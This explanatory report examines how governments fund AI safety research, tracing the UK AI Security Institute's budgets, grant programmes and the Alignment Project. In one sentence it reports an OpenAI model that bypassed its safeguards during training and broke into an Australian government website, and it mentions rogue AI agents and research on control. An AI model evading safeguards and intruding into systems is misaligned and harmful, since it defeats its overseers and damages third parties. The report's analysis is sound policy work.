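# Public Funding for AI Safety Research: How Government Programmes Start and Whether They Grow

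## How public research money is granted and how its growth is measured

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves), robustness (keeping it reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and work against misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Companies and charities fund much of it, and governments fund some through state institutes, grant programmes, research agencies and shares of larger science budgets. Each funder defines the field differently, so two national totals rarely count the same things. Many of the public programmes began with a small or temporary sum, and their supporters usually hope that the funding will grow and that a law will protect it. Checking whether either has happened requires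 some knowledge of how governments budget and spend money.

The economic case for public funding depends on who gains from the results. A company keeps part of the benefit of testing its own product for dangerous behaviour, but no single firm has much reason to pay for a general method of catching deception in models, because the method would help its rivals just as much once it was public. Governments also need their own experts, because officials who cannot test a system have to take the developer's word for its safety. The usual objection is that public money may buy work that companies would have done anyway, since they hold the most advanced models and pay the highest salaries. That objection is strongest for product testing that a firm needs in any case, and weaker for research that anyone can use.

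### From request to payment in the United States

Funding for a US programme starts with the President's budget request, which must reach Congress by the first Monday in February but sometimes comes late. Each agency then sends Congress a document justifying its share. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber study the requests and draft the spending bills (Saturno and Lynch, 2023, *The Appropriations Process*). Congress can give more than the President asked for, or less, or nothing.

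An authorization is a law that creates a programme or sets its spending ceiling, but it provides no money. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, explains that Congress may fund an authorized programme below the stated amount or not at all, even where the law authorizes "not less than" a certain sum. Congress can also fund a programme whose authorization has lapsed, because the requirement to authorize first comes from House and Senate rules, not the Constitution. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) linked $461 billion of 2022 appropriations to 422 expired authorizations. A bill that authorizes $50 million a year for AI safety is therefore weak evidence of what any laboratory will receive.

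The appropriation is the law, or the line in a law, that lets an agency spend. It usually covers one fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September, though Congress can make money available for several years or without a time limit. An account normally receives one lump sum for many activities, so a programme of ten million dollars may have no line of its own. Its share may appear instead in the explanatory statement, where negotiators from the two Appropriations Committees set out how agencies should divide the money. Such text does not bind an agency as a statute does, according to Aherne (2023), in *Appropriations Report Language*, but Congress expects agencies to comply and can make a passage law by referring to it in the act. More often the act only confirms the statement's standing. For example, section 4 of a spending act in the Congressional Record (2026) for 14 January gives the statement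 the same effect on the allocation of funds as a conference committee's joint statement.

The agency must then obligate the money, which means making a legal commitment such as a signed grant or contract. The payment, called an outlay, can come years later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, notes in its budget glossary that committed money stays available to settle bills for five years after the appropriation expires. One year's payments therefore partly reflect decisions from earlier years. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) cautions that agencies may not have immediate access to funds after enactment, since they also wait for the White House budget office to release them.

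These figures can differ widely. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) compares four of them for the main research account of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory.

| $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account | 857.2 | 1,249.2 | 729.2 | 1,000.0 |
| Of which laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
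| Of which projects chosen by members of Congress | 0.0 | 405.3 | 0.0 | 274.6 |

The account grew by 46% between 2025 and 2026, while funding for the laboratories fell by about 1.6%. All the growth came from projects that members of Congress had directed to particular outside recipients. Under the House draft for 2027, the account would receive $271 million more than the President requested, and the laboratories would receive $3.8 million less than he requested for them.

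Congress rarely passes its annual spending bills on time. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) reports that Congress has passed at least one stopgap law, or continuing resolution, in all but three of 49 fiscal years, and that agencies have spent an average of 118 days a year on such funding. A stopgap usually gives each account a reference level, often last year's sum, multiplied by the fraction of the year that the stopgap covers. An account that received $10 million last year would get about $2 million under a 72-day stopgap (10 × 72/365). Unless Congress writes in an exception, the law typically forbids new activities and agencies hold back final decisions on new grants, so a programme that was to start or double in October has to wait.

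Congress funded most or all of the government through stopgaps rather than regular acts for the whole of fiscal years 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2015) observed that formula-based stopgaps carry no explanatory text even when they last all year. A programme that depends on a sentence in the explanatory statement then has no new written allocation, which probably gives the agency's managers more room to shrink or expand it.

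The US government began fiscal year 2027 on stopgap funding that runs to 11 December 2026. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular appropriations bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. Trapnell thought another stopgap was the most likely next step (*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Programme figures for 2027 were then still requests or drafts.

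### Spending Reviews, Estimates and outturn in Britain

Public research funding in Britain starts with a Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' spending limits for several years. The 2025 review covered day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30. These limits are provisional. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute in London, noted in its *Spending Review briefing* (2025) that the government would revisit the 2028–29 plans in 2027.

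A department with a spending limit still needs Parliament's permission to spend, which Parliament grants one year at a time by voting on documents called Estimates. The Hansard Society's *What role does Parliament play in the Spending Review* (2025) sets out the order. Before the financial year opens on 1 April, the government asks for about 45% of each department's budget. Main Estimates for the rest follow in late spring or early summer, and an Act gives them legal force. Supplementary Estimates adjust the sums early in the next calendar year. After the financial year closes, the department reports its outturn, the amount it actually spent, in audited accounts.

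Members of Parliament may propose to cut an Estimate but not to raise it. They also do not vote on how a department divides the money within each broad limit, according to HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026), so officials can move funds between programmes during the year. The decision that matters for a small research institute is therefore made inside the department, and outsiders may learn of it only from a press release or an annual report.

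Departments also move money between years. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counts research and development as capital spending, along with items such as digital infrastructure. DSIT (2026) asked Parliament to lower its 2025–26 capital budget from £14,669.5 million to £14,486.3 million. The largest reason was that it had moved £180 million for European programmes into later years.

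### Four ways of spending the money

Officials can use the money to hire permanent research staff who can read classified material, test a model in confidence before its release and answer a minister's question the same week. Salaries recur every year, so a one-off sum is poorly suited to paying them, and the state has to compete with very rich companies to recruit researchers.

A grant pays outside researchers, mostly in universities, for a project they have proposed. The funder chooses the field, and the researchers choose the question and normally publish what they find. Grants support a wide range of work and train people, especially doctoral students. Because they give the funder little control, they are a poor fit for an agency that needs a particular test done by a set date.

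In contracts run by programme managers, the manager, often a scientist on a fixed term, first chooses a technical goal. The manager then pays several teams to pursue it by different routes, checks their milestones and drops those that fall behind. This funds progress on one defined problem, and may produce a tool or a demonstration that something is possible. Because such programmes are designed to end, the end of one does not mean that the agency has lost interest in the subject. The agency's total spending on the subject is a better guide to growth.

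Co-funding combines public money with money, computing or model access from other sources. GAO defines a public-private partnership as an arrangement between a public agency and a for-profit company in which each contributes skills and assets. In AI safety, charities and foreign governments also take part. Co-funding can give a government things it could not easily buy, such as access to an unreleased model. The partners gain some influence over priorities, which is awkward if one of them makes the systems under study. The published total may also combine public cash with donated computing, valued by the donor.

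### Three kinds of legal mandate

A new research programme does not necessarily need a new law. British ministers may do anything that statute does not forbid, provided Parliament votes the money. But if a service has no other legal basis, HM Treasury accepts the annual spending Act as sufficient only if the cost stays under a set amount or the service is expected to last no more than two years. It also sets further conditions, including that no bill on the matter is before Parliament. A pilot can meet these terms, but a sizeable permanent institute needs either an existing power wide enough to cover it or a new Act. American agencies, by contrast, may perform only functions that a statute gives them, though that statute can be old and general.

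A statutory mandate may be a law that creates a body. The minister or agency head can then no longer abolish the body alone, but it may continue to exist on a very small budget because the law does not guarantee its funding.

Other laws assign tasks, such as testing models or reporting to the legislature each year. Saturno, citing an 1886 Supreme Court case, writes that in the United States Congress does not repeal such a duty merely by failing to appropriate enough money for it. The agency must still do the work, but unless another law allows it, the agency may not pay for that work with money Congress appropriated for something else. Officials can cite the duty in the next budget round, though how much this helps them is an empirical question.

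Only a law that reserves money acts on the budget directly. One such law, a set-aside, requires agencies to spend a fixed share of a larger budget on one purpose. A 3% share of a $1 billion research budget yields $30 million. If the budget falls to $800 million, the share falls to $24 million, even if no one votes to cut the programme. Legislators can change or repeal a set-aside like any other law. In the act that founded the Department of Energy, Congress required annual authorization for appropriations made under it. Saturno treats such clauses as instructions from Congress to itself, which it may follow or change.

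### Measuring whether a programme has grown

Scaling here means a lasting rise in the money a programme actually receives each year. Measuring it requires comparing the same kind of figure for the same programme from year to year. For the United States, that figure is the enacted sum, or the agency's allocation where the act has no line for the programme. For Britain, it is actual spending (outturn) for past years and the current budget for the present year. Sums that a minister has announced, a President has requested or Congress has authorized belong in separate columns, as do plans for distant years. The Treasury often revises those plans upward at the next review, according to the Institute for Government's *What is a spending review?*

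The next step is to remove inflation by dividing each year's cash by a price index set to 1 in the base year. Measured growth depends a good deal on which base year is chosen. The director of the IFS (2025) said of the 2025 Spending Review that growth looked strong when counted from 2024–25 but tighter when counting only the years from 2026–27. For a pilot that opened mid-year, the first full year is the fairer base.

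Some budget increases are only bookkeeping. DSIT's capital budget for 2025–26 was £1,330 million above the previous year's outturn, but the timing of invoices had raised its budget for European programmes by £1 billion. Not all public bodies restate earlier figures when they take over work from elsewhere, but DSIT did so when it took over cyber security work from the Cabinet Office, so that the two years would be comparable.

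Multi-year totals cause the most confusion. DSIT announced £38.6 billion over four years for UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. That averages £9.65 billion a year, about 4% more than the 2025–26 capital budget of £9.24 billion, before adjusting for inflation and assuming that the two figures cover the same spending.

In an invented example, a government spends £25 million on a one-year safety pilot, then announces £125 million over five years. Newspapers report a fivefold increase. The table shows two ways of paying out the £125 million, assuming prices rise 3% a year.

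| £ million | Even payments, cash | Even, pilot-year prices | Front-loaded payments, cash | Front-loaded, pilot-year prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot year | 25 | 25.0 | 25 | 25.0 |
| Year 1 | 25 | 24.3 | 35 | 34.0 |
| Year 2 | 25 | 23.6 | 30 | 28.3 |
| Year 3 | 25 | 22.9 | 25 | 22.9 |
| Year 4 | 25 | 22.2 | 20 | 17.8 |
| Year 5 | 25 | 21.6 | 15 | 12.9 |

With even payments, the budget never rises, and by year 5 its purchasing power is about 14% below the pilot's. Front-loaded payments are easier to misread because cash funding is up 40% after one year, but by year 5 the programme has about half its original purchasing power. If a company provided £25 million of the headline total as computing time, the public money would average £20 million a year.

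### Why growth does not show that the pilot worked

If a programme passes this test and its real annual budget doubles, the growth could have several causes. The pilot may have persuaded ministers to spend more. It may also have made no difference, because whatever led them to start it, such as public alarm about a new generation of AI systems, kept getting stronger and would have increased the budget anyway. The government may have planned the larger programme from the outset, with the pilot as its first instalment. Or the overall science budget may have risen, which can increase funding for programmes regardless of their quality.

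Selection bias is also a problem. Programmes that grew have websites, annual reports and people who can describe their history, while those that lapsed after two years are harder to find. A list of successful programmes that began small is therefore of little use in estimating a new programme's chances. Officials also tend to pick promising subjects for pilots.

Measuring a pilot's effect on funding would require knowing how much money the same subject would have received without the pilot, or with a large programme from the start, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitutes are similar subjects that had no pilot, and records from the time in which decision-makers gave the pilot's results as their reason for spending more. A favourable evaluation is weaker evidence than it looks, since a programme can work well and still owe its larger budget to something else. It is similarly hard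 to tell whether a law increased a programme's funding, because legislators tend to write mandates for programmes they already favour and would have funded anyway. Studies of many budgets can control for some of these other influences, but a single case history mostly cannot.

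## The UK AI Security Institute: from a £100 million taskforce to a permanent budget

The AI Security Institute is a unit of the British civil service. Its staff test advanced AI models, often before release, and study how these models can fail or help people do harm. The institute has had four names since 2023 and has worked under three prime ministers. It has no basis in an Act of Parliament, but in October 2026 the Treasury announced a large increase in its funding.

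### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is a large AI system that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Besides safety, ministers wanted Britain to have its own AI infrastructure and public services to start using the technology. They compared the new body to the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. The announcement did not split the £100 million by year or between safety research and the other aims, so the sum cannot be treated as a first-year budget for safety research.

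Ministers appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's first chair in June, and under him it turned towards safety. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November Sunak launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the end of an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park. The institute kept the safety research and testing, while the taskforce's other work stayed with officials elsewhere in DSIT, the science ministry.

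The government also promised to hold the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. It did not say how much that level was. The original £100 million would have averaged £50 million a year if it had covered the two financial years to March 2025 and had all been spent on safety, but both assumptions are uncertain.

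Ministers made that promise a little over six months after they announced the taskforce. By then its researchers had given some demonstrations at Bletchley but had not published a full set of test results. The government therefore committed itself to long-term funding before anyone could have judged the work, even though the taskforce's temporary name and one-off funding made it look like a pilot.

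Labour took office in July 2024, and in February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the name again, to the AI Security Institute.

### Staff, pay and computing

For most of its life the institute was a directorate of DSIT, a division of the ministry with no legal identity of its own. It describes its design as "like a startup in the government", which in practice has meant hiring from AI companies and universities on unusual terms. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. This combined a civil service salary with a technical allowance and fell outside the normal pay framework for government digital specialists. Senior researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times as much.

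Several of the institute's leaders came from the organisations whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, a former interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

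The institute had just over 30 technical staff in London in May 2024 and later reported more than 100, in addition to people in policy, operations and strategy. In October 2026 the AI minister still spoke of "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Most of the growth therefore came in the early years, although such round figures could hide a moderate rise or fall since.

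Salaries for these specialists take up a modest part of the money. If 100 people each earned £145,000, their pay would come to £14.5 million before pensions and tax. That is less than a quarter of the £66 million the institute cites as its yearly funding. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, contractors and grants.

The institute uses some resources that its budget does not cover. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing through a national network of AI computers and a programme to build a very large supercomputer. Many other researchers share these machines, so adding their value to the institute's budget would be misleading. AI companies also let the institute test models before release.

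The institute does most of its research in-house. Staff study whether AI systems can assist cyberattacks, copy themselves, or manipulate users. They also study how well safeguards prevent misuse, how reliably models behave as their developers intend, and how people could keep control of a model that doesn't. They publish testing software that anyone can adapt, including a widely used package called Inspect. For external research, the institute says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants, a figure that may include partners' money. Even if all £15 million were the institute's own and it spent the money in a single year, that would be less than a quarter of that year's budget.

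### A flat budget that began with a cut

The June 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, this was part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. It looked like strong growth compared with the £100 million of 2023.

In October, DSIT (2025) gave the institute's yearly budgets as £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Those last four years add up to the £240 million. Despite the larger headline figure, the annual budget therefore falls by 9% in cash terms and is then frozen. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 will buy what £55.4 million bought in 2025–26, which is 16% less than the starting budget. At 3% inflation, the fall is 19%.

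According to a footnote to the table, the money "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations" until 2030. DSIT was planning to keep the institute about the same size, which would have required savings or extra money because salaries rise. The footnote doesn't suggest that officials thought poorly of the institute's work. They had decided to keep it, which was a success of a kind for a two-year-old body with no legal protection.

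The rest of the table makes the decision look more deliberate. Of the nine organisations and programmes listed, seven were to receive more cash in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The exceptions were the institute and Britain's payments for European programmes. DSIT attributed the fall in the European payments to the end of a temporary guarantee scheme and a correction in Britain's favour. Over the same period, the allocation for UK Research and Innovation was to rise by 13%. The institute's £240 million was about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT planned to spend on research and development over the four years.

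All these figures are plans, and DSIT cautioned readers to treat them as a guide. It said it might move money between years or away from programmes that underspent, so the institute could end up spending more or less than £66 million or £60 million.

### The extra £120 million

Four days before the Budget of 28 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute. It is unclear how the money is divided between years. Professional Security (2026) and the trade association techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) give only the total.

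How the £120 million is divided greatly affects the trend. The table shows three ways of adding it to DSIT's earlier plan, assuming that plan still stands.

| £ million, cash | Plan of October 2025 | Extra spread over four years | Extra spread over three years | Extra all in 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 2026–27 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 2027–28 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 180 |
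| 2028–29 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 60 |
| 2029–30 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 60 |
| Total from 2026–27 | 240 | 360 | 360 | 360 |

If the Treasury spreads the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, 52% more than in 2025–26. At 3% inflation, the real increase by 2029–30 would be about 35%. Spreading the money over four years would produce a real increase of about 21%, but this is less likely because seven months of 2026–27 had already passed when the Chancellor spoke. Either even spread would count as scaling. The institute would not have scaled if most of the money went on a single large purchase, such as computing, because it could then end the decade with the same £60 million as before.

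WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story from 30 November, a month after the Budget, put the American counterpart's allocation at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, or roughly £60 million at that summer's exchange rate. This figure fits the old plan, and the reporters had probably not counted the increase, so the comparison does not settle the matter.

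The £120 million appears to be new money for the institute, though it could still come from savings elsewhere in government. The Treasury calls it additional, which implies that it comes on top of the £60 million a year. techUK, a lobby group that follows such budgets closely, also describes the package as new money for AI security and cyber defence, but considers the quantum technology funding a repackaging of existing sums. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that the government has fully funded all the Budget's policies over the forecast period, but that statement does not identify the source of any particular sum.

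Funding for the later years could also change. Healey (2026), the Chancellor, said in his *Budget 2026 speech* that the next Spending Review would come in 2027. Ministers could use it to make the increase part of the institute's regular budget, or let the increase lapse.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The same package created a second body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government. A further £65 million will go to monitoring for biological threats and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes the lab as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. The government hopes charities will add to the lab's funds.

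Two AI companies are also due to contribute. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, which are prepaid use of its models, plus access to its most capable relevant systems. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The government's headline figure of up to £300 million includes these pledges, and only a third of it is public cash. The companies set the price of the credits themselves, and supplying them may cost much less. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, will collaborate on research without a stated sum.

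Only part of this is AI safety research. The lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, whether a disease arises naturally or someone makes it with AI's help. The second case is misuse of AI, but most of the work would be worth doing even without that risk. Adding the lab's £100 million to the institute's £120 million would therefore overstate how much British funding for safety research has grown.

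### Why the budget rose in 2026

A year before the Budget, DSIT had planned only to maintain the institute. The dates of several events in between help to separate the possible causes of the change.

The institute's researchers had been publishing for well over a year when DSIT drew up a plan that cut its budget, so their record alone cannot explain the timing of the increase. The Treasury justified the increase by the institute's future work, which was to keep testing new systems and to develop technical standards, and cited no particular finding. Standards were a growing part of the job. On 12 October Narayan said the institute would take a significant role in shaping them internationally, and that the government would publish a first list of priorities that afternoon. Ministers probably chose the institute for this work partly because its record was respected. That record also influenced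 the design of the Biosecurity Lab, which the Cabinet Office compared to the institute when explaining how the lab would attract technical talent.

AI incidents fit the timing better. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report on the announcement, linked the package to concern over security incidents in recent months, when companies were testing OpenAI and Anthropic models. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and broken into an Australian government website for health statistics. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. In Britain, 32 government services went down temporarily, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The Treasury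 announced its package two days later. Officials normally settle sums of this size well before a Budget, so the PHP flaws may have affected how ministers presented the money more than how much they gave.

The other items in the package support this explanation. The Treasury gave £70 million to a new centre for finding weaknesses in British computer systems and £60 million to a national "cyber shield". Professional Security also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps). These new ventures had no results to show, but they received money in the same week as an established body, so the most likely cause is something that affects the whole subject.

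techUK had also lobbied for more funding for the institute in its Budget submission that September, and it counted the £120 million as a win. But it had also asked for a tax credit for investment in open-source AI and for financial help to smaller firms adopting the technology, and ministers granted neither. The submission may have made it easier for ministers to act on an existing preference, but it is weak evidence that techUK created that preference.

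A general rise in AI spending explains even less. techUK put the whole AI package at more than £700 million, of which the institute received about a sixth. But in 2025 the government had set aside £2 billion for its AI plan and still budgeted for a cut at the institute.

The change of prime minister probably also mattered. Andy Burnham took office in July 2026 and gave the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that in November he told a parliamentary committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen in importance since he took office. That remark came too late to show what the Treasury was thinking in October, as did the late-November cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham linked to AI tools while investigations were still going on. Still, the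 best explanation for the increase is that the summer's incidents alarmed a new government that had already decided to treat AI as a central issue, and that the institute already existed to receive the money.

### What ministers can change without Parliament

No Act names the institute or sets out its duties. Its spending probably rests on a general power in the Science and Technology Act 1965, which allows ministers to pay for scientific research. That power is enough to fund a research unit for decades, but it gives the institute no protection from ministers and no authority over companies.

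Labour had planned to change this. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme for Parliament, the government said it would seek to establish legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year. The law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The government did not pass the law within that year. By October 2026 Narayan was saying only that the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

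Ministers could make substantial changes to the institute without a vote in Parliament. When Kyle renamed it in February 2025, he also narrowed its remit. It would concentrate on serious risks that affect security, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

In July 2026 Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* records in one line that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. At the end of November the footer of the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

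In theory, Burnham could have closed the institute just as easily, because Parliament does not vote separately on its budget. A statute would have required him to ask Parliament first, and might also have given the institute a right to see models before release. Without that right, the government needs the companies' consent to see them. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 30 November 2026, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

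In his October speech, Narayan described the factory inspectorate of 1833, which started with four inspectors for thousands of mills, as a modest beginning that established an important principle. He also drew a comparison he did not intend, because an Act of Parliament had created those inspectors' posts and they could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

So far, operating without a statute does not appear to have reduced the institute's funding. The institute has kept most of its budget, and then gained more, under governments of both main parties. The lack of a statute may even have helped, because ministers could set up the institute within months and officials could redirect its research as models changed. But a statute would mainly protect the institute from a government that wanted to close it, and no government has wanted to yet.

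### Disputes over remit and independence

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, immediately criticised Kyle's change of remit. It objected that he had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's work and might leave a range of harms unaddressed. When he announced the new name, Kyle had said that the institute's work would not change and that the sharper focus would protect citizens from people who might use AI against them. The immediate effect on the AI Security Institute's research was probably small, because it had always spent most of its effort on severe risks. But the decision removed bias from the country's main public programme for AI safety, and nobody announced equivalent funding for it elsewhere.

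The move to the Cabinet Office worried people closer to the institute. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste time. Industry estimates in the same article put the possible delay at six months. Downing Street replied that spreading DSIT's functions across government would make technology a direct engine of economic growth. That reply addresses industrial policy more than Hogarth's concern about keeping staff. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported critics' fears of a weaker institutional focus on AI safety, but also described the new arrangement as a stronger centre for AI policy. The Budget three months later supports the second view, at least on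 funding.

Being close to the centre of government makes the institute less independent. In September 2026 Leung became both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This gives the institute a direct way to get its findings to ministers, but it also means that one person helps lead the research and advises on the policy it is supposed to inform. The institute also relies on AI companies for early access to models and for many of its recruits. It argues that these close relationships let it influence the companies' safety decisions, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it softens criticism to keep its access.

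By the autumn of 2026, these doubts had appeared in Parliament's magazine, where Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder.

A letter the two directors sent to Burnham in late November is the best recent evidence that the institute can speak frankly. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This was uncomfortable for a government promoting AI as a source of growth. The letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, which no law required him to do.

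## The Alignment Project and the UK institute's smaller grants

Besides its in-house research, the institute has run three grant programmes for outside researchers since 2024. The first two were small. The third, the Alignment Project, is much larger and combines British public money with contributions from other governments, charities, investors and several of the companies whose models the institute tests.

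### Seed grants for systemic safety

The British government announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Systemic safety means protecting the parts of society that AI might disrupt, such as hospitals and financial markets, rather than making the models themselves safer. Researchers in any field could apply if they worked in Britain and had a host organisation that could receive the money (UK government, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, 2024). By October the programme was worth £8.5 million, according to BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (2024).

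The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, describes a pilot programme with a first phase of exploratory grants of up to £200,000 and a second phase of larger ones. The institute stated in advance that it would judge the first phase mainly on whether it found promising directions for the larger grants and whether the grantees developed a shared understanding of the field. Recipients would own their discoveries but had to make every reasonable effort to share them and to release any software under an open licence.

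Two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) managed the review. More than 300 organisations and teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. If all 20 received the maximum, the awards would total £4 million and leave about £4.5 million of the announced sum for the second phase and running costs.

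The winning projects had little in common beyond the broad theme. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham set out to design a process for investigating AI incidents and learning from them. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, joined a project on using AI safely in high-hazard industries. Other projects studied AI risk training for union workers and privacy risks from smart wearable devices.

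There is no sign that the second phase took place, and the institute does not appear to have given a reason. By mid-2025 its grants page described the first 20 projects as under way and invited applications to a different fund. Peter Kyle had narrowed the institute's remit in February 2025, and this may explain the apparent lack of a second phase, since research on workplace skills is hard to present as national security. But several of the 20 projects dealt with infrastructure and cyber risks that fitted the new remit well.

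### The Challenge Fund

The institute opened its next programme on 5 March 2025, weeks after changing its name. Turner reported in *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* that the programme had £5 million in total and offered grants of up to £200,000. Its priorities included safeguards against misuse, protection of critical systems and human oversight of AI that acts on its own. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply without a British partner.

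The AI Security Institute ran the selection itself. Under the terms in its *Grants*, a staff member called a research sponsor helped each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal before the final decision. Applicants also had to propose research that would not happen without the grant, but every applicant has a reason to claim this, and the funder can rarely check.

At first the institute planned to pay only when a project finished, so a small charity would have had to cover months of salaries from its reserves. After three months and over a hundred applications, it switched to monthly payments for work already done, according to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for contract notices, lists the fund as closing on 1 August 2025. Its £5 million would have paid for 25 grants of the largest size or 100 of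 the smallest. The institute does not appear to have published how many it made, so outsiders cannot tell whether it spent the money.

### How £15 million became £27 million

Two days before the Challenge Fund closed, the institute launched the Alignment Project with "over £15 million". The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, also promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and private investment in companies working on alignment. It is unclear whether the £15 million included the credits.

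In February 2026 the AI Security Institute named its first 60 grantees and raised the total to £27 million (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the extra £12 million. The other £6.4 million came from five other new partners, earlier backers who gave more, or both.

| Type of backer | Names | Sums stated in the British announcements |
|---|---|---|
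| British public bodies | The institute, UKRI, the research agency ARIA | None |
| Other governments | The AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia | None |
| Technology companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in credits from AWS |
| Charities, research organisations and investors | Schmidt Sciences, CIFAR, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None |

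These figures give only an upper limit on the share that came from British public money. Subtracting OpenAI's money leaves about £21 million, or about £16 million after also subtracting the AWS credits, if the total includes all of them. The true share must be lower, because a dozen other backers also contributed. The AI Security Institute says it can mobilize £15 million or more in grants, but this matches the whole coalition's launch total, so it probably includes partners' money.

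The Alignment Project's increase from £15 million to £27 million happened within a single round and did not give it a larger annual budget. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's contribution let the fund support more of the proposals that reviewers had already assessed. The average award was about £450,000. At that rate, £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, so the added money probably funded more than two dozen good proposals that would otherwise have been rejected.

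### From a short pitch to a signed grant

The project's research agenda has two broad aims. One is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, which researchers call control. The other is to design systems that do not try. Applicants could come from universities, non-profit organisations or companies anywhere in the world and did not need a background in AI safety. Companies faced additional terms set by the funding partners.

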